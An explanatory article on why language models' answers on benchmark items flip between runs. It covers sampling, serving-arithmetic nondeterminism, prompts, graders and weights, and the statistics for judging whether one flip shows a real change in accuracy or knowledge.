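# Single Answer Flips on Benchmarks as Evidence of a Change in Model Knowledge

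## What an answer flip is and what it is taken to show

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers grade each of a model's replies right or wrong and report the share of right replies as its score. Sometimes a model gets a question right in one test and wrong in another, which is called an answer flip. An observer may conclude from a flip that the model has lost a piece of knowledge. This can be correct, but flips have several other possible causes, some of which operate even when nobody has changed anything.

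Suppose a history benchmark contains the question "In which year did Portugal and Castile sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?", with the options (A) 1479, (B) 1492, (C) 1494 and (D) 1529. A tester sends it with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". A system prompt is text placed before the user's message that sets the model's role and tone. The model correctly replies C. The tester then changes the system prompt to "You are a travel agent. Reply with one letter", and the model replies D. This is a plausible mistake, because the same two powers signed the Treaty of Zaragoza in 1529, which drew a second line on the far side of the globe. The tester concludes that the travel-agent role has damaged the model's knowledge of history.

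The treaty question is an *item*, one question in a benchmark that a grader marks right or wrong. A *run* is one pass in which the model answers an item or the whole benchmark. An *answer flip* is a change in an item's grade between two runs, in either direction. The *prompt configuration* is the system prompt, wording, answer format, examples and any other context sent to the model with the question. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) describes four prompt configurations used on the same items from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The baseline has a system prompt about a very intelligent assistant, a short prefix before the question, and a suffix after the options that prescribes the form of the reply. One variant drops the suffix. The other two replace the prefix, one with a polite request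 and the other with "I order you to answer the following question".

### How a model arrives at a graded answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

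Here uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It can pick by sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, or by greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of four candidate tokens with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Suppose these tokens are the letters C, D, B and A in the treaty question, where C is the right answer. A model that samples at temperature 1 then answers correctly in 44% of runs. Changing only the rule for choosing among the same scores raises this to 59% at temperature 0.5, 95% at temperature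 0.1 and 100% with greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding removes randomness from the choice of answer, but it also magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the travel-agent prompt raises the score of D from 0.9 to 1.3 and leaves the other scores unchanged. At temperature 1, the probability of C falls from 0.44 to 0.38 and that of D rises from 0.33 to 0.42. A tester would need many sampled runs to notice this shift. Under greedy decoding, the same change in score makes the model switch from always answering C to always answering D.

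Even greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same text every time for the same input and model, can vary in practice because the rounding of the arithmetic can depend on how the hardware processes requests together. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on the company's earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors reject any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 Astra. Testers of these models therefore cannot request greedy decoding. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and since each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early difference in phrasing can change the rest of the reasoning.

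Testers then need a procedure for turning each text reply into a grade of 1 or 0. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, extract the chosen answer from replies to multiple-choice questions, check mathematics with symbolic software, and have several judges grade open questions. Each procedure can produce its own kinds of errors. For example, a program that searches for the phrase "The correct answer is (C)" will wrongly record a failure if the model writes "They signed it in 1494". Replies to open questions can also be neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a language model as grader, with extra labels for replies at a different level of detail and replies it cannot verify, and exclude both kinds from the score. If the treaty question had no options, their calculation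 might exclude the reply "in the 1490s", while a strict two-way grader would mark it wrong.

All this gives each item a *success probability*: the share of runs in which the model would answer it correctly under one fixed setup. Write Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. Then

P(Y = 1) = Σ P(reply) × grade(reply),

where the sum runs over every reply the model could produce and the grade is 1 or 0. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the same thing in terms of a random seed: the grade depends on the question and on the seed, and a new seed can bring a new grade. A single run yields one value of Y. It does not yield the probability behind it, any more than one toss tells a gambler how a coin is weighted.

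Testers estimate an item's success probability by asking the question repeatedly. Meincke and colleagues put each question to the model 100 times under each prompt configuration. They report results under three rules for passing an item, which require all 100 answers to be right, at least 90, or at least 51. A model with 95 right answers fails the item under the first rule and passes it under the second, so an item can change from pass to fail without any change in the answers. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a scientific simulator, sorts items more coarsely, using four runs of the same model. Items with no right answers count as always wrong, items with four as always right, and the rest as items that flip. An item with a success probability of 0.9 still has about a two-in-three chance of being answered correctly in all four runs and counted as always right.

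The definition is also restricted to one fixed wording. Faghih and colleagues point out that a benchmark item is only one way of asking an underlying question. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" have the same answer, but a model may do better on one than on the other. They measure accessibility, which is the probability of success across many equivalent wordings with the rest of the setup held constant. A model could answer the benchmark's wording correctly in every run and still have low accessibility.

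### Three claims that one flip may be used to support

The tester in the treaty example could mean at least three things by "damaged the model's knowledge of history". The most modest is an *item-level shift*, a real change in the success probability of this one item. A broader claim is an *accuracy effect*, a real change in average success on the kind of question the benchmark samples, here history questions. The third is a *knowledge change*, a change in the information stored in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the network uses to compute its scores.

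Which of the first two matters depends on the purpose of the test. Wang gives the driving test as a case where people care about the particular questions, because the authorities publish the list and candidates are supposed to learn it. Similarly, someone who wants an AI system to settle one famous open problem cares only about that problem. With most benchmarks, the questions are a sample and people care about the ability behind them, so a single item matters little by itself.

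The claims are independent of each other, as a small example shows. In it, three items stand for all questions of the kind, and the numbers are success probabilities before and after some change.

| What changed | Treaty item | Second item | Third item | Average | True claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, mixed result | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.60 | Item-level shift |
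| New prompt, general gain | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.70 | Accuracy effect |
| Further training adds the treaty's date | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.60 | Knowledge change |

With the mixed result, the treaty item becomes much harder for the model and another item becomes easier by the same amount, so the average does not change. With the general gain, the model improves on history, but its chance of answering the treaty item correctly stays the same. With further training, the model learns the treaty's date but does no better on the item, because a model can do well on a multiple-choice item without knowing the fact it tests. If it has stored what happened in 1479, 1492 and 1529, it can reach 1494 by elimination, so storing the date itself adds nothing to the score.

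In every row, the treaty item could flip from right to wrong between two runs, because its success probability is never 0 or 1. In the row with the general gain, an observer who saw this flip would conclude that the model had got worse at history, although it had improved.

### What a change of prompt leaves untouched

When only the prompt changes, the claim that the model's knowledge changed is wrong, and no statistics are needed to show it. Prompting does not update a model's weights. It changes the context and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for one particular input, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The tester in the example changed only the system prompt, so the same weights produced both C and D. Whatever information about Tordesillas those weights held in the first run, they still held under the travel-agent prompt.

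At most, then, the flip shows a change in how the model used the knowledge it already had or in what the tester gave it. The change may be in recall, the production of a stored fact on request, which can fail even when the fact is stored. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club. The change may also be in reasoning. A model that reaches 1494 by elimination may need to write out the steps, and the instruction to reply with one letter leaves no room for that.

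The prompt may also supply information, true or false. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until the 2026 final, so a model trained during that time has memorized a fact that is now out of date. A prompt that names the new champions can make the model's answer right or wrong, depending on whether the name it gives is correct. Jurafsky and Martin use the term "in-context learning" when material in a prompt improves a model's performance, but this learning lasts only while the material is in the context, because the model's weights stay the same.

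Even if knowing a fact just means being able to answer questions about it, a model that fails a reworded question has not thereby stopped knowing the fact. Calderon and colleagues define knowledge by behaviour. In their sense, a model knows a fact if it answers mostly correctly on every one of a set of questions about it, which differ in phrasing and direction. Because the definition covers the whole set, a model that reliably fails one phrasing did not know the fact even when it answered another phrasing correctly. The same applies to system prompts if the set includes them. A repeated failure would therefore be evidence about what the model knew all along, rather than evidence of a loss.

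The argument assumes that both answers came from the same weights, which a tester should check. Someone who runs a downloaded model can be sure of this, but the model name in a request to a commercial service does not always guarantee it. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can configure a fallback model to handle requests that Claude Opus 5.5 declines. If a new prompt triggers a safety filter that the old one did not, the two answers may come from different weights, and the prompt is then only an indirect cause of the flip.

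### Where a flip can come from

Five sources cover most cases:

- Sampling. The same model receives the same input and draws different tokens.
- Serving arithmetic. Small numerical differences between runs tip a close choice between tokens. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) contains an instance in which a small model changed its answer to a question about attentive parents after the testers had merely shuffled the order of the items.
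- The prompt. This includes the order of the answer options and any settings that go with the request, as well as the wording.
- The grader. The reply can stay the same, word for word, while a new extraction rule or a different judge changes its grade.
- The weights. A developer trains the model further, compresses it, or replaces it with a new version. Only here can a knowledge change be the cause, and even here it need not be.

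In ordinary use, several of these change together. A developer who moves from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 gets new weights and, unless the request specifies an effort level, a default of medium instead of high. The effort level controls how much the model thinks before it answers. If the treaty item flips after the move, the cause may be the new weights, the lower effort level, or random variation in sampling.

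## How much one flip can show, by probability theory

The strength of a flip as evidence depends on how often flips happen when nothing has changed. For a single item, that frequency follows from the model's probability of answering correctly.

### Flips when nothing has changed

Suppose a model answers the treaty question correctly with probability p in every run, and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), and the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is the same. So

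P(flip) = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals one half, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Success probability p | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that ten runs do not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

If a model gets an item right 95 times in 100, which most people would count as knowing the answer, two runs on that item still disagree almost one time in ten. The formula is symmetrical, so an item that the model nearly always fails, with p = 0.05, flips just as often. If the model gets that item right in the first run and wrong in the second, it will seem to have lost knowledge that it never reliably had.

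Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that repeated runs are not independent if the provider caches replies. If the service sends a stored reply again, the second run is a copy of the first, and the model looks steadier than it is.

Over a whole benchmark, the expected flip rate is the average of 2p(1 − p) across the items. Wang derives the same quantity as a variance. The difference between two runs' grades on an item is 1, −1 or 0, and its square is 1 exactly when the item flips. The variance of the difference between two runs of an unchanged model therefore equals the expected flip rate.

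The average flip rate can hide large differences between items. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had language models judge which of two replies was better, ten times for each comparison, at temperature 0. Each comparison's flip rate was the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs that disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark, the average was 4.9%. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on roughly seven comparisons in eight. On the rest, about 40% of pairs disagreed, which corresponds to two or three dissenting verdicts out of ten.

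### How far one flip should move the odds

To estimate the probability that a flip reflects a real change, an observer also needs to know how often flips occur when something *has* changed. Dividing that frequency by the frequency of flips when nothing has changed gives a Bayes factor. Multiplying the odds of a real change before the observation by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it. The calculation below is original, though built from standard parts, and applies to an item that the tester chose before seeing any answers.

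One hypothesis is that the item's success probability is unchanged. Another, called "redrawn" here, is that the old success probability has been replaced with one drawn at random from those of all the items in the benchmark.

Let μ be the model's average success probability. The variance of a single right-or-wrong grade, for an item picked at random, is μ(1 − μ). Part of it comes from differences between items, because some are harder than others, and the rest comes from the model answering the same item differently in different runs. Let r be the share that lies between items. If all items are equally hard, r is 0. If the model always passes some items and always fails the others, r is 1. Statisticians call r the intraclass correlation, and Zhou and colleagues define it in the same way. Then

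P(flip if unchanged) = 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − r)

P(flip if redrawn) = 2μ(1 − μ)

Bayes factor = 1 / (1 − r)

The first line is the average of 2p(1 − p) again, written in terms of r. The second line holds because a redrawn item is unrelated to the original, so the two runs are like runs on two unrelated items. The factor is the same whether the answer flips from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is one third and the Bayes factor is only 1.5. Wang finds that the U-shaped Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution fits the success probabilities on many benchmarks well. With this distribution, r is one half and the Bayes factor is 2.

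Direct measurements for single models are mostly higher. Zhou and colleagues ran models five times on each of 99 programming problems at temperature 0.3 and found values of r from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports values from 0.735 to 0.958 for four small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice items. Results can be much less stable on tasks that require many steps. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025) tested models with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use. At GAIA's hardest level, r was only 0.304 for GPT-4o, which makes the Bayes factor about 1.4.

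The next table combines the factor with three starting points. Each of the last three columns gives the probability that a flipped item has really changed.

| Share r between items | Bayes factor | If 1% of items changed | If 5% changed | If 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 7% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 17% | 51% | 83% |

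After the same flip, a real change can be very unlikely or quite likely, depending largely on what the observer had reason to believe beforehand. Someone who has only added a polite phrase to the prompt might start by putting the probability of a real change near 1%. On a typical benchmark with r = 0.75, one flip raises that to 4%. Someone who has replaced the model with a new version should start with a higher probability.

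Cacioli's data allow a rough check. Cacioli sampled ten answers per item from Llama 3 and ten from its successor, Llama 3.1, and used a criterion called the Reliable Change Index to decide which items had changed. Each version also gave one greedy answer per item. The greedy answers flipped on 246 of the 425 changed items (58%) and on 83 of the 1,572 others (5%). The Bayes factor is therefore about 11, and a flip raised the probability of a real change from 21% to 75%. The formula would give a Bayes factor of about 4 for these two models. Greedy decoding probably accounts for much of the gap, because it removes most of the random disagreement between runs. The criterion also leaves small shifts, which seldom produce a flip, out of the changed group.

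"Redrawn" is an extreme alternative, since real changes rarely erase all trace of how hard an item was. If the old and new success probabilities of changed items instead have a correlation of 0.8, with the same average and spread as before, the Bayes factor is (1 − 0.8r)/(1 − r), which is 1.6 at r = 0.75 and 4.8 at r = 0.95. On most benchmarks, then, one flip is almost no evidence of a gradual change. A change that reversed the grade every time would give a larger factor than redrawing does, but under any hypothesis the factor cannot exceed one divided by the flip rate of an unchanged model, which is 50 for a flip rate of 2%.

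A tester can do better by first learning how often the model answers the particular item correctly. Say the model's average success probability is 0.6, and many earlier runs show that it answers the treaty item correctly 99% of the time. A wrong answer under the new prompt is then 40 times as probable if the item was redrawn (0.4) as if it was not (0.01). If the earlier runs show 50% instead, a wrong answer is slightly *less* probable if the item was redrawn (0.4) than if it was not (0.5).

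These odds concern an item-level shift only, because redrawing leaves the average success probability where it was.

### Significance tests with few observations

Many testers use significance tests, which need no starting odds. These tests give a p-value, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers treat p-values below 0.05 as significant.

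McNemar's test, devised in 1947 for before-and-after data, is the usual test for a change in accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. Let b be the number of items that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. Items with the same grade both times don't affect the difference between the two scores, so the test uses only b and c. If the average chance of success has not changed, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, and b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

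Kübler and colleagues argue against judging a model by its number of flips, because flips occur even when testers repeat the same command on the same model. Nobody can derive from theory how many to expect, but theory does give the expected share in each direction, which is one half.

One flip is equivalent to a coin coming up heads on a single toss. The two-sided p-value, which counts lopsided results in both directions, is 1, the highest possible value. If all n flips go the same way, the p-value is 2 × (½)ⁿ. This gives 0.0625 for five flips and 0.031 for six, so at least six are needed to get below 0.05. If one flip goes the opposite way, at least eight must go the main way, and if two do, at least ten must.

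Other versions of the test have slightly lower thresholds. Kübler and colleagues test only for a decline, which halves the p-value, so five flips are enough. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious. It allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, but the actual rate was barely above 3%, even with 100 pairs. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided p-value. The mid-p version also needs five flips in one direction, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. McNemar's original formula, a large-sample approximation, needs four. For one flip, the mid-p value is 0.5 and the original formula gives 0.32, so no version of the test makes a single flip significant.

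To check for a shift on a single item, the tester can instead run that item several times under each setup and compare the success rates. Fisher's exact test suits small numbers of runs. It takes the total number of right answers as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least that unevenly between the setups. The most extreme outcome is that every run succeeds under the old setup and every run fails under the new one.

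| Runs per setup | Old setup | New setup | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 right | 0 right | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 right | 0 right | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 right | 0 right | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 right | 0 right | 0.029 |
| 5 | 5 right | 0 right | 0.008 |

The first row shows the ordinary single flip. Even three successes followed by three failures do not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. At least four of each are needed. With five runs per setup, one run can break the pattern, since five right answers against one give a p-value of 0.048.

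Few real changes in success probability are so clear-cut. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.8, a tester needs about 36 to 39 runs per setup by the standard formulas, or around 45 with Fisher's more cautious test. Detecting a small change near the top of the scale takes far more runs, with over 400 per setup needed for a fall from 0.95 to 0.90. A single run before and after can also miss a large change. If the treaty item's success probability drops from 0.90 to 0.40, the two runs get the same grade 42% of the time.

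Repeated runs on one item can establish a shift on that item, but they provide little evidence of the model's accuracy on other questions. Zhou and colleagues show that unlimited repetition reduces the variance of a benchmark score by a factor of at most 1/r, which is about 1.34 at their median value of r. By the same arithmetic, a thousand runs on the treaty item carry no more information about history questions in general than one run on each of one or two items.

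### Flips that an observer has picked out

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the item in advance. Usually, though, someone looks through two sets of results, notices a flip and then asks what it means.

If a benchmark has 1,000 items and a noise floor of 2%, meaning that 2% of items flip between runs when nothing of interest has changed, two runs will differ on about 20 items, roughly ten in each direction. The chance of no flips at all is about two in a billion. An item chosen beforehand has only a 2% chance of flipping, but an observer who can pick any item after seeing the results is practically certain to find a flip, so the existence of one is no evidence of change. Even with 35 items, the chance of at least one flip is just over half.

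Trying many prompts on one item has the same effect. If the model answers the treaty question correctly 95% of the time regardless of the system prompt, a tester who tries 20 system prompts once each has a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. The tester may then report that the prompt that preceded a wrong answer damages the model's knowledge of history.

Selected items also tend to move back toward the average when the tester runs them again. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the nineteenth century after noticing that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) explains how it misleads psychologists who select participants, trials or items after seeing the data. In a simulation of 200 people, scores on two tests had a correlation of 0.28. The quarter of people with the lowest scores on one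 test averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on that test, but only 0.34 below on the other. In general, the expected distance from the mean on the second measure, in standard deviations, is the distance on the first multiplied by the correlation.

For two runs of an unchanged model on the same items, that correlation is r. A model with 60% accuracy on 1,000 items and r = 0.75 fails 400 items in the first run. A tester collects these failures, adds "think carefully" to the prompt and runs them again. If the addition has no effect, the model will still get 15% of them right, or 60 items, and the tester may report that the prompt recovered 60 answers. If the tester had also rerun the 600 successes, about 60 of them would have turned into failures.

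The drift is stronger for items that someone picked because they flipped, and its size depends on where the flips come from. A 2% noise floor could arise because every item has a success probability of 0.99, in which case 99% of the items that went from right to wrong will be right again in a third run. It could also arise because 4% of the items have a success probability of 0.5 and the model answers the rest the same way every time, in which case half of the flipped items will be right again. In both cases, the flipped items go from 100% right to 0% and then recover partly or almost fully, although no success probability changed.

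The remedy is to set aside the runs that drew attention to the item and collect new ones under both setups. Rerunning only the new setup is not enough. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains that, without an equivalent comparison group, people can easily mistake regression to the mean for a benefit of a medical programme. In a benchmark, the old prompt on the same items provides that group. If the treaty item was a lucky success at first, new runs under the old prompt will show this.

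### When answers are deterministic

A single flip is conclusive if the same input always produces the same output and the grader is just as consistent. Every success probability is then 0 or 1, an unchanged item never flips, and r equals 1, so the Bayes factor 1/(1 − r) has no upper bound. The flip proves that the output changed, and therefore that something involved in producing it changed too.

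With deterministic answers, the flip from C to D in the treaty example shows that the new prompt as a whole changed the answer, but not which part of the prompt was responsible. The cause might be the travel-agent role, the demand for a single letter, or the combination. Running each sentence separately could tell these apart.

A tester also needs evidence that the answers are deterministic, and a fixed model version at temperature 0 does not guarantee it, as Ayyagari's inconsistent judges show. Repeating an item provides this evidence only gradually. If the model answers an item correctly ten times out of ten, its success probability could still be as low as 0.74, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Raising that lower limit above 0.95 takes 59 correct answers in a row.

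Even when a model's answers are deterministic, a single question doesn't measure its accuracy. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the same questions would give the same scores. But the number right would typically vary by about five with a different set of 100 questions, and the second model's lead of two is well within that range.

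## Repeated runs with nothing changed

Running a benchmark twice with the same model, prompts and settings directly measures how often answers flip without any change in the model. Even with greedy decoding, the two runs often give different answers, on well under 1% of items in some tests and more than 10% in others.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

The variation starts with rounding. In a number format that keeps three significant digits, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240, so the total depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. Language models commonly run in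 BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch and spreads the arithmetic over the cores of a graphics processor (GPU). With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

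The calculations that produce a model's answers hardly ever add numbers in order of arrival, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects an older explanation that answers vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result each time, down to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would also repeat its outputs, but a tester controls only some of those requests. This account fits an earlier finding by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024). In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, they got varying answers at temperature 0 from five models on other companies' servers. When they ran one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its answers were identical every time.

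Rounding changes the chosen token only where two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a case. In one run, a model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after identical text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have".

Rounding has little effect on probabilities when the model is nearly certain. If the gap in score between two candidates shifts by a small amount δ, the probability p of one of them changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much probabilities varied between runs in four models, on Nvidia and Huawei GPUs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The size of the variation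 was similar in all four models, so Fu and colleagues suggest that some models are less stable than others because they face more close choices or write longer answers.

Once two runs differ by one token, the text that follows can differ too. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which ran through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader would probably have marked them the same on a question about Feynman's birthplace.

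### The same model on different machines

Yuan and colleagues tested how much such divergence changes benchmark scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 setups. The setups combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The weights and prompts stayed the same.

The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, varied the most. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its standard deviation across the setups was 9 percentage points, which is equivalent to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, its standard deviation was 1 point. The two models that do not reason at length had standard deviations just under 2 points on AIME'24.

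Higher numerical precision removed most of the variation. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point across setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time, which makes it impractical for many services.

### Flip rates on 3,380 items

Two runs can have similar scores even when individual answers flip, because items that go from right to wrong offset others that go from wrong to right. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) therefore compared runs item by item, using Qwen3 4B Instruct on one GPU with greedy decoding. The 3,380 items came from GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs).

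Rane ran an unchanged reference setup five times. For three runs, Rane restarted the software and sent the requests in the same order. For the other two, Rane shuffled the requests, which changed only the make-up of the batches.

Between two restarts, 24.56% of the texts differed in at least one token, but only 3.01% of the extracted answers and 1.38% of the grades differed. Between a restart and a shuffled run, the figures were 29.00%, 3.57% and 1.72%. Most differences changed the wording but not the answer, and some changed one wrong answer into another. Rane graded 10,140 replies a second time and every grade was the same, so none of the differences came from the grader.

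Rane also altered seven serving settings, one at a time, that would not affect any answer if the arithmetic were exact. One was prefix caching, in which the server stores its calculations for text shared by several prompts. Switching it on moved accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, less than one item, but flipped 1.62% of the grades. One flipped item was a word problem whose answer is 26, which the model had solved in all three restarts. With prefix caching on, the reply matched the original for the first 46% of its characters, then included one extra word in a restated sentence, and the calculation that followed ended at 13.

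Changing each of the seven settings flipped between 1.47% and 1.78% of grades, about as many as shuffling did, though someone who saw only this item might conclude that prefix caching had damaged the model's arithmetic. The choice of floor affected which differences counted as significant. Rane had planned to compare the settings with the restarts. By that rule, three of the seven flipped significantly more grades than a restart, but so did both shuffled runs, in which no setting had changed.

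Storing the key-value cache in FP8, an 8-bit format, had a clear effect of its own. The server uses this cache to keep intermediate values for earlier tokens while a model writes, and FP8 saves memory but loses precision. The FP8 cache flipped 3.36% of grades, about as many as 8-bit weights did. Its *excess flip rate*, the observed flip rate minus the noise floor on the same items, was 1.65 points when Rane used the shuffled runs as the floor. Accuracy rose by only 0.13 points because the flips nearly cancelled out. Compared with one reference run, 63 items became right and 61 became wrong. None of these flips reflects a change in stored knowledge, since the weights stayed the same.

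| Difference between the two runs | Texts that differed | Grades that flipped | Grades that flipped with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart only | 24.56% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Order of requests | 29.00% | 1.72% | 0% |
| Prefix caching | 29.6% | 1.62% | 0% |
| FP8 cache | 54.2% | 3.36% | 3.91% |

### A floor of zero

The last column of the table comes from a second version of the experiment. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, and a *batch-invariant* kernel adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels and repeated the Feynman test, and all 1,000 texts were identical. When Rane used the same kind of kernels, the restarts, the shuffled runs and all seven settings reproduced the reference text token for token on all 3,380 items. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because fixing the order of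 the additions removed every flip except those caused by lower precision.

Batch-invariant kernels are somewhat slower. In an early test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, while Rane measured a slowdown of about 4%. But they make answers deterministic, so one run before a change and one after it are enough to attribute every flip to the change. When two tokens are nearly tied, a trivial change to the input can still change which one the model outputs.

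### How many reruns a floor needs

Rane turned the comparison into an automatic check for companies that change their serving software. A change fails if its excess flip rate is clearly above 0.5 points. To test the check, Rane treated each of the three restarts in turn as a new setup and used the other two to measure the floor. Nothing had changed, so all three should have passed, but the second restart failed.

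This was because the two remaining runs made only one pair, and they happened to be unusually similar. The first and third restarts differed on 25 items, whereas the first and second differed on 62. The second restart therefore had an average flip rate of 1.70%, against a floor of 0.74%.

This spread is wider than independent flips would produce. The three pairs differed on 47 items on average, and if flips were independent, about 95% of pairs would differ on between 33 and 60. Many flips in a run therefore probably have a common cause. For instance, if two restarts happen to form similar batches, their rounding will match on many items at once. Rane recommends at least three reference runs, some with shuffled requests, since real traffic never arrives in the same order twice. Real traffic also varies in timing, which Rane expects to raise the floor further. Every unchanged run with batch-invariant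 kernels passed.

### Longer tasks flip more often

When Rane shuffled the requests, about 6% of MATH500 items flipped, compared with about 0.4% of MMLU items. MATH500 supplied 15% of the items but about half of the flips. Its solutions can run to thousands of tokens, and a close choice between tokens can go the other way at any point. The model answers the treaty question with a single letter, so there are far fewer chances for this to happen.

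Rane also tested whether the token margin, the gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the runner-up, predicts which items flip. Since a reply contains many tokens, Rane used the 10th-percentile margin, the value that only a tenth of the reply's tokens fall below. The tenth of items with the smallest values accounted for 70% of the flips under the seven harmless settings. In a random pair of one flipped and one unflipped item, the flipped item has the smaller margin 89% of the time. But reply length predicts flips almost as well, scoring 88% on the same test, so measuring margins adds little if a tester already knows which replies are long. Atil and colleagues had already found that older models' answers agreed less often across ten runs on tasks with longer replies.

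AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps using tools, have higher flip rates still. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tested a system that gives a coding agent feedback after a failed attempt, using a benchmark of 50 web projects with 20 chained tasks each. Since the feedback comes only after a failure, they treat first attempts with and without the system as reruns of the same setup. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped with the model MiniMax M2.7, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. They attribute the flips to variations in the agent's environment, such as a web server starting late or a command timing out, which lead the agent to take a different path.

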